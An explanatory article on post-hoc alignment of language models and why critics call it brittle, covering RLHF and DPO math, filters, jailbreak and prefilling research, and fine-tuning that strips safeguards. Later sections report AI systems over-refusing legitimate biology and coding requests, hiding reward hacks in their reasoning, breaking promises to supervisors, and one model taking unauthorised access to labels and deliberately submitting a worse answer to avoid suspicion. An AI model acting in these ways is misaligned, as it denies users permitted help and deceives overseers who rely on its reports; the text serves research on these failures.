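# Post-hoc alignment of language models by fine-tuning and output filtering, and why critics call it brittle

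## What post-hoc alignment is and who objects to it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Developers call the result a base model. Post-hoc alignment is whatever they do after that to make the model behave acceptably. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. They can add filters, which are separate classifiers that read prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. They can also use selection, in which the system writes several answers and returns the best.

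Developers trained ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for capability first and values second. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) explain that early models could do so little that developers concentrated on making them more powerful, and the training procedure was already in place by the time a wider community worried about values. Training models to refuse harmful requests came later still. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early account of fine-tuning a model to do what users ask, describes a model that still produced harmful text on request. Its developers thought refusal was important but difficult, because whether a text is harmful depends on the context in which it is used.

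### Why a base model continues harmful text

A language model assigns a probability p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) to every token that could follow the tokens t₁ to tᵢ₋₁. It generates text by sampling one token from that distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this as the standard description, and it applies to both base and aligned models.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. The usual penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and these penalties are summed over the whole corpus. The penalty depends only on p, not on what the text is about. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69 whether the document is a bread recipe or a racist pamphlet. So a base model given the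 first lines of a racist pamphlet will tend to continue in the same vein, because such pamphlets usually do. Aydin and colleagues describe the base model as a "mixture of personas", a blend of everyone who wrote the training text, and the right context can bring out any of them.

Making a model bigger does not by itself make it behave better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models of increasing size on a random sample of 1,000 prompts and scored the continuations with an automated toxicity detector. Without alignment, toxicity rose steadily with model size for both toxic and harmless prompts. Even simple interventions, such as putting a well-behaved example conversation before the prompt, reduced toxicity, and on toxic prompts they helped larger models more.

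### One request through a deployed assistant

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This model is a good example because *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its safeguards in some detail.

The request first goes through an input filter. On Fable 5, this filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trains to sort cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. Ransomware is in the prohibited class. When the classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5 and the user gets a notice, according to the launch text quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

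An input filter can stop requests that look dangerous, but it works less well when the danger depends on who is asking. An attacker and a tester hired by the network's owner may type the same sentence, and for now Anthropic blocks both. It also sets the classifier to flag many requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Users experience this margin as over-refusal, in which the system declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

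If the ransomware request gets past the filter, it reaches the model, where refusal training should take effect. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the notation of *Safety Context Injection* (2026), it replaces the model's parameters θ with new ones θ′ that make a refusal more probable. It can't guarantee a refusal, because the model still draws its answer token by token from a distribution in which the compliant answer has some probability.

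At this point, a developer can have the system generate n answers, score each and return the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. This prevents a harmful answer if at least one candidate is a refusal and it gets the highest score. But if all n candidates contain working ransomware, the system will still return ransomware.

An output filter then checks the answer before the user sees it. Unlike the input filter, it can catch harmful text produced in response to a request that looked innocent, but it will miss harmful text that it cannot recognise. Finally, Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. This cannot take back the first answer, but it can expose a user who keeps trying. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds that the major laboratories have increasingly converged on layered designs of this kind because they believe that aligning the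 model will not secure it on its own.

### Four complaints in one word

Critics call all this brittle. They mean at least four things by it, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Critics who call post-hoc alignment brittle most often mean that unfamiliar prompts defeat the safeguards. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that a model can act on far more inputs than any fine-tuning set can cover, and LeCun makes much the same argument. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tried in two years of government testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The answers it extracted were nearly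 as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Another complaint is that further training removes the safeguards. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, stress that this happens even when the new training data contain nothing harmful, so a well-meaning developer who adapts a model to some trade may unknowingly deploy a less safe one. Safeguards can also be removed deliberately, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which ten adversarial examples were enough. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute that the accidental loss is inevitable. They blame poor choices of settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and by choosing better ones they cut the rate of unsafe answers from a starting point of 16%. This doesn't stop a malicious developer,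 who can choose whatever settings do most damage. The complaint applies only to models that outsiders can train, which are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and those offered through commercial fine-tuning services.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) connect these two complaints in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They trace many of the failures under simple attacks and harmless fine-tuning to alignment that mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

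The filter is often a weaker model than the one it guards, because it has to read every message and developers keep it small to limit the cost. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this gap can make a more capable model easier to attack, if the model and the attacker can communicate in a form that the filter cannot interpret. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation).

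The last objection, which would apply even if selection worked perfectly, is that it uses too much compute. Generating sixteen candidates takes sixteen times as much compute as generating one, plus the compute needed to score them. The developer spends this on every request, including harmless questions about the weather as well as the rare request for ransomware.

### The cycle of patches

Williams-King and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, compare safety fine-tuning to the long contest between attackers and defenders of ordinary software, in which each defence blocks the last attack but not similar ones.

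Their closest parallel is memory corruption. Programs in older languages such as C keep instructions and data in the same memory, and an attacker can supply malformed data that the computer treats as instructions. Such errors still make up about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of work on defences. The lasting fixes were to write in languages that prevent the error or to prove the code correct. A language model has a purer form of the same weakness, because the developer's standing instructions and the user's message arrive as one string of text with no strict boundary between them. Anything a user writes may therefore act as a command. One short stock phrase overrode developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

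Williams-King and colleagues also compare safety fine-tuning to the security retrofitted to the internet. Networks announce which addresses they can reach through a protocol that has no built-in authentication, because its designers assumed some trust. A network can therefore announce routes to addresses it does not own. Redesigning the protocol now would cost too much, so engineers build secure layers on top of it.

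They also argue that defending a model is harder and more expensive than attacking it. Bloggers with few resources maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while a defence takes substantial effort and generalises badly. An average professional codebase has 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines. NASA reduces that to 0.01 for a 400,000-line application, at about $30 million a year, or $75 per line per year. They conclude that attackers will keep winning until designers build models for security from the start, ideally with mathematical guarantees.

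The critics' account of the problem is more convincing than their proposed solutions. Programmers who gave up on C had safer languages to move to, but nobody has yet built the equivalent for language models. Williams-King and colleagues list research proposals, but concede that the most desirable theorems involve things like human intentions, which are hard to formalise. The internet example also gives some support to post-hoc alignment, since everyone uses an internet that adds secure layers on top of an insecure protocol.

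Fable 5 was jailbroken and patched in its first month. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that users had got round the model's cybersecurity restriction almost at once. Separately, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after release, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The episode is consistent with both views, since the fix targeted one technique, as the security researchers would predict,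 and the bypass fell within the safety margin, where Anthropic says it expects bypasses.

### What the defenders claim

Few defenders of layered safeguards claim that these stop every attack. Anthropic writes that probably no AI model can be made fully robust to jailbreaks, and aims instead to make successful jailbreaks narrow, expensive and quick to fix. In the month before the Fable 5 launch, it doubled the number of staff working on the problem.

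Some evidence supports this more modest aim. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours and a new attack to break the second. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) credits such gains to engineering effort rather than smarter models. Williams-King and colleagues prescribe the same remedy for an arms race, with the defender investing heavily until attacks are no longer easy. But the gains are uneven. Biological misuse is among the best defended subjects, and on open-weight models anyone can easily remove the refusals and switch off the filters.

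Much of the disagreement is therefore about what safeguards are for. The institute sees their job as delaying misuse while society prepares, and by that standard seven hours is a real improvement on ten minutes. Someone who wants a guarantee will conclude that both systems failed.

### Two ways to build safety in

Critics who want safety "built into the objective" may have either of two quite different things in mind.

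Some critics want to change what the model learns in pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) write that post-hoc methods "are brittle" and argue that it is hard to make a model unlearn unsafe material once it has absorbed it. They therefore filter and rewrite the pretraining text. Aydin and colleagues compare current practice to putting lipstick on a pig, and want values in the data from the first token.

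Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, compares two ways to train an anti-racist language model. The first is to remove racist documents from the pretraining data. But a user could still ask for an essay in favour of a racist thesis, and the model might manage to write it by generalising from other essays and similar statements. The second is to leave the documents in, treat pretraining as "learning knowledge", and use fine-tuning for "learning behavior", so that the model responds to such a request by arguing against the thesis. Wu preferred fine-tuning, and compared it to teaching a child about racism instead of sheltering the child from it. He also predicted that better models would strengthen the case for fine-tuning, because they would infer the racist intent without having seen it in training, making filtering less effective, and would learn values from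 fewer examples.

The second prediction also suggests a weakness, because a model that learns good behaviour from a few examples can lose it after a few as well. The same efficiency seems to explain why ten adversarial examples can undo a model's refusals. On the first prediction, Maini and colleagues go beyond filtering and turn harmful web pages into lessons that explain the harm. This is roughly Wu's advice about the child, applied one stage earlier.

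The other meaning concerns what a system optimises when it acts. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In his Harvard lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", and complains that language models "mimic behaviors from the training set". In a Paris talk of February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that language models rely on fine-tuning for safety. LeCun's worry is about engineering; he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He proposes a planner that predicts the results of possible actions and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. Some of the cost terms, called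 the guardrail objective, penalise unsafe outcomes and cannot be altered. He was still arguing for this design at Brown University in April 2026, where he said it was potentially dangerous to act without being able to predict the consequences (Brown University, 2026).

Safety pretraining, like fine-tuning, changes the model's parameters, and the resulting model still writes by sampling one token at a time. A guardrail objective would apply when the system chooses what to do, and would be only as reliable as the system's predictions and its definition of harm. Advocates of safety pretraining would also keep more of current practice than LeCun, who wants a different kind of system. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that early and post-hoc alignment could compensate for each other's flaws, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changes to the pretraining data complement post-training.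 *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a study of how to transfer pretrained safety between models, gives every model the same safety post-training before comparing them.

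## How fine-tuning changes a model's answers

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model already assigns to its answers, rather than giving it a list of forbidden ones. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides the usual procedure into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. OpenAI used all three in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Later methods replace some of these parts, but the underlying arithmetic has changed little.

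### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works like pretraining on different text. People, or a stronger model, write a good answer to each of several thousand prompts. The developer then trains the model on these answers with the same −log p penalty as before, usually counting only the answer tokens. Suppose the model gives the first token of a demonstrated refusal a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 1.61. Training might adjust the parameters until the probability is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.11. The combined probability of all other possible first tokens then falls from 0.8 to 0.1 only because probabilities have to add up to one, not because anyone marked those tokens as bad.

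SFT may account for more of a model's behaviour than its place in the training sequence suggests. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The two sets had similar scores on ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating in a programming task. The team had not expected this, and warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

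Writing ideal answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which gives every answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). In the standard version, the gap between two scores predicts how often a rater would prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

When the reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A gap of 0.5 between the scores predicts that 62% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The scores can only reflect what the raters noticed, so if raters miss a false claim in a confident answer, the reward model learns to score such answers highly.

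In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above average. When the reward model is trained on human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, its scores become less reliable as the text becomes stranger. Maximising the score alone would produce odd text that happened to score highly. Developers usually guard against this by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

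### What the reward does to each answer

The developer then looks for the tuned model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the answers that π gives, π₀ is the starting model (normally the one that SFT produced, rather than the base model) and β is the price of moving away from it. This problem has an exact solution. Written out, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). A little rearranging turns that into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), where

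π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the second term depends on π. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, the best possible tuned model is π*.

The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. That factor is positive for any finite reward, so an answer that was possible before tuning is still possible afterwards, however low its reward. Removing it altogether would require a reward of minus infinity.

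Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a harmful answer and a safe one, and β is 0.2. If the safe answer scores 2 points higher, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by e^10, or about 22,000, and the chance of the harmful answer falls to about 0.005%. If the reward model misjudges the gap as 0.5, the factor is only e^2.5, or about 12, and the harmful answer still has a 7.6% chance.

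| Reward gap in favour of the safe answer | Raters predicted to prefer the safe answer | Chance of the harmful answer after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 7.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 92.4% |

The exponential turns modest errors in the reward model into large errors in the tuned model's answer probabilities. If the reward model predicts 62% agreement where the truth is 88%, the harmful answer becomes about 1,700 times as likely. In a million such requests, about 76,000 users would get the harmful answer instead of about 45. Lowering β suppresses bad answers further when the reward model is right, but it also makes the tuned model follow the reward model more closely when the reward model is wrong.

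The assumption of even starting odds matters because the actual odds depend on the prompt. If some context makes the harmful answer 22,000 times as likely as the safe one under π₀, the tuned model is equally likely to give either answer, even if the reward model scored both perfectly. Su and colleagues see this as a flaw in the objective, because the KL term keeps the tuned model close to a starting model that may itself be inclined to comply with a harmful request. They alter the objective to favour safe responses, without adding computation to training. They report that this beats ordinary RLHF on two collections of jailbreak tests without making the model less useful in conversation.

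The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training does not reach because developers stop early and the model must use one set of parameters for every prompt. On requests unlike those in the training set, the effective gap in reward may be much smaller than the one the reward model would have assigned. Z(x) does not indicate when this happens.

### Variants of the recipe

Running reinforcement learning against a separate reward model is laborious and often unstable. In 2023 a team at Stanford showed that developers could avoid both parts. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), turns the formula for π* around so that it gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

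r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the rater formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves a penalty that the developer can apply directly to the language model. For each pair of answers, training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to its starting value and lowers the rejected answer's.

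DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, so it has the same limit. Training on preferences also doesn't always make a model safer. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tracked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, through its stages of training. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. The preference data seems to be the cause, because the researchers could largely predict the changes from the dataset before any training (a rank correlation of 0.74). A developer who collects comparisons to make a model more helpful may undo some of the caution it learned from demonstrations.

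Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, uses a model instead of people to judge whether answers are harmful. The developer writes a list of principles. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then uses the rewritten answers as demonstrations for SFT. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developer trains a reward model on its choices. This saves people from reading and labelling much unpleasant text, and makes the standard explicit so that people can debate it. But the developer still trains the model on a reward, which reweights its answers in the same way as before. If the judging model misapplies a principle, it can repeat the same error thousands of times.

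In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method for training reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI gives a model its safety policy, has it reason about how the policy applies to each request, and keeps the examples that a judge model rates highly. It then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason from them without being shown the policy. Next comes reinforcement learning, with a judge that is given the policy. During this stage, OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the judge to avoid teaching the model to write misleading reasoning. An accident at Google later showed that this concern was justified.

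The variants so far combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, so a very helpful answer can score well despite being somewhat harmful. Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University proposed in 2023, separates the two. Raters judge each quality independently, and the developer trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, which gives harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Training aims to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. To do this, the algorithm maximises r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the cost, raising the multiplier λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average cost is below.

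This means the developer doesn't have to guess in advance how much harm a unit of helpfulness is worth. However, the constraint applies to the average cost, so with a limit of zero, ten answers with a cost of −1 each offset one with a cost of +10. Once training has settled on a λ, replacing r with r − λc in the reweighting formula again gives every possible answer a positive probability.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) treats KL-regularised reinforcement learning and DPO as competing methods for reaching the same goal, and examines how well any algorithm could do with a given reward and starting model. Its limits assume an ideal reward model. A better algorithm can bring a developer closer to these limits, but it can't correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

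### A proof that suppressed behaviour can return

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that the right context can undo this kind of tuning, provided the model meets certain conditions. They score every sentence between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measure a model's alignment by the average score of the sentences it produces. They then treat the model as a blend of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

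P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α may be tiny, but it must be greater than zero. P₋ must be bad enough that its average score stays at or below some negative number γ after any prompt whatever. The two parts must also be easy to tell apart. In text that P₋ produces, each further sentence has to favour P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount on average, measured as a difference in log probability. Call that amount d. (Wolf and colleagues call it β, a letter already taken here by the KL penalty.)

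Under these conditions, and for any small ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than

(1/d) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The reason is Bayes' rule. A model that blends two kinds of writer has to shift its weight, as the text goes on, towards the writer more likely to have produced it. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^d, so the prompt grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/d sentences.

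In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found plausible values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for d. The first range puts the weight of the bad part between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Even with so small a weight, the formula gives prompts of only one to seven sentences when ε is 0.1.

Some defences lengthen the prompt needed to misalign a model. A standing instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens it in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's early refusals become part of the context and count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more in total. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds only log n / d sentences to the required prompt. Wolf and colleagues also point out that a strict limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, since a better aligned model takes a longer prompt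 to misalign.

It is less clear whether real models meet the conditions than whether the algebra is right. Assuming a blend is safe, because any distribution can be split in two, but the other conditions are stronger assumptions. Few people would expect a model's bad side to stay bad after every prompt, including a friendly question about gardening. The gap d also has to persist however long the text becomes, although Wolf and colleagues show that their result still holds if the gap shrinks gradually.

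Nobody knows how to extract P₋ from an actual model, so the experiments used stand-ins. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to display an undesirable behaviour and used it as the bad part, with the original model as the good part. As the prompt grew, the original model began to display the behaviour at about three sentences, as their fitted curve implied, and an aligning instruction delayed this by about one sentence. These results are respectable support for the mechanism. But the behaviours tested were attitudes, labelled "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration" in the dataset, and expressing an unpleasant attitude is quite different from giving competent help with a weapon. Llama 2 also dates from 2023.

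In the same experiments, the estimated d was five times as large in the RLHF-tuned model as in the pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to elicit, because it separates that behaviour more sharply from the rest. To offset a fivefold rise in d, tuning would have to raise log 1/α fivefold too, for example by cutting a behaviour's weight from one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

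Su and colleagues object that this earlier theory treats a language model as a generator of single sentences, and they build a theory for longer answers. They divide a request into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how the user puts it), and assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query changes only their probabilities. They first formalize the base model's tendency to continue harmful text, with a bound on its error. The bound loosens as harmful prompts become rarer, and is a hundred times as loose if they are 1% of the total. They then prove that no alignment of the usual kind can rule out jailbreaks. The proof assumes that alignment leaves the harmful answers from pretraining in place, which is already much of the conclusion. The reweighting formula is a good reason to accept this assumption for RLHF.

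Both proofs give reason not to expect a guarantee from fine-tuning alone. They don't cover filters, and developers can't use them to estimate how many hours an attacker would need to break a system released this year.

### Refusing harmless requests

Fine-tuning can also go wrong without an attacker, and ordinary users are most likely to encounter over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless questions. In a case that parallels the last row of the table, if the reward model wrongly scores a refusal 0.5 points above a helpful answer to a harmless question, the tuned model will refuse 92.4% of the time. A reward model can easily make an error this small when the question uses the same vocabulary as a dangerous one.

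On older tests, developers have nearly stopped models from refusing harmless questions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. They refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder. The XSTest rates may be low partly because developers have long been familiar with that kind of question. The models refused between 59.7% and 98.4% of harmful requests.

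Biologists fare worse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of frontier models on biology research prompts of varying sensitivity. The models refused 20% of the prompts written as legitimate requests and partly held back on another 18%. Three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts but 51.9% of the borderline ones, so risk alone can't explain its refusals. The higher rate for legitimate prompts came from four subfields concerned with biological design.

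Fine-tuning does not cause all refusals of harmless prompts. On another hard set of such prompts, OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 before the model could finish an answer, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals, and retraining the model would not have prevented those. Tests can also miscount refusals, because many detect them by looking for stock opening phrases. This method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a proper reading of the answers gave 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. Claude Opus 5 declines in a more conversational way, so the method gave it a rate of 7.0% instead of 11.5%.

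### Learning what the grader rewards

Cases in which training appears to succeed are more worrying. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may differ from what the developer wanted. For example, a programming model can earn the full reward by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty on shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features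 of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while acknowledged ones fell by only a tenth. The reweighting formula predicts this shift. If two attempts use the same shortcut and only one discusses it, a penalty on the discussion lowers that attempt's score and leaves the other's unchanged, so probability moves to the silent attempt. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which strongly suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty takes away one of the few ways a developer can notice hacking.

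Besides particular shortcuts, a model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented papers and news articles. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behaviour then comes from what they learned about the grader and the leadership.

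The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving capabilities. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the task without it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so reinforcement learning had widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

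The method passed a check on a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. This version shifted 86 points towards the grader's preference, against 33 for the unmodified model. The main limitation is that the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning for capabilities can instil, but not how much of it later safety training removes. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would remove all of it, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety grader will reward would earn full marks, so training would have nothing to correct.

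Released model families show signs of the same thing. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

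However, the effect did not appear in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), which compared Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's run and Olmo's differ in too many ways for one failed replication to identify the cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, including reward seeking. If this is right, the usual remedy of training on a wider range of situations could make reward seeking worse.

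All this makes it hard to tell how much of a model's good behaviour comes from alignment training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, and its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. It also calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but uses only "somewhat unlikely" in the supporting claim about the training processes.

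Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. A risk that is low for that reason will not stay low as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

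## Where refusals sit in the network and how further training removes them

A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests chooses the examples and the rewards, but not how the network adapts to them. Several groups have examined trained models to find out what changed. They compared aligned models with their base models token by token, looked for patterns of internal activity that accompany a refusal, and removed parts of the network to find the ones that refusals depend on. The change looks small by each method, which helps explain why a little further training can undo it.

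### The first few tokens

The clearest measurements come from the 2025 paper in which Qi and colleagues traced many jailbreaks to the opening of the answer. They had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position in these answers, they computed the KL divergence between an aligned model's next-token predictions and those of its base model, which had no safety training. In both the Llama 2 and the Gemma models they tested, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, meaning that well into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted much the same continuation as the base model.

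A few opening words can be enough to make a base model refuse. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. People who write those words seldom go on to comply, and the base model had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it an opening phrase. The aligned Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to the same requests.

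The weakness arises because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer 10,000 times less likely, the whole answer becomes 10,000 times less likely, even if nothing after that token changes. But if something then gets the model past the first token, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 produced harmful text 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens.

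They blame the training data. People who write demonstrations don't begin to explain a burglary and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. (The exact solution to the RLHF objective would favour recoveries too, so on this account the shallowness comes from real training falling short of it.)

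Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, look for the cause in the training process instead. Training adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, by following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the penalty fastest. They argue that this signal weakens over the course of an answer. An early token affects every later prediction, so the weights that shape it receive corrections from many parts of the penalty. A late token affects fewer predictions and depends on a longer context, which they say weakens the signal further. On this account, the model fully learns the opening of the answer but only partly learns the rest.

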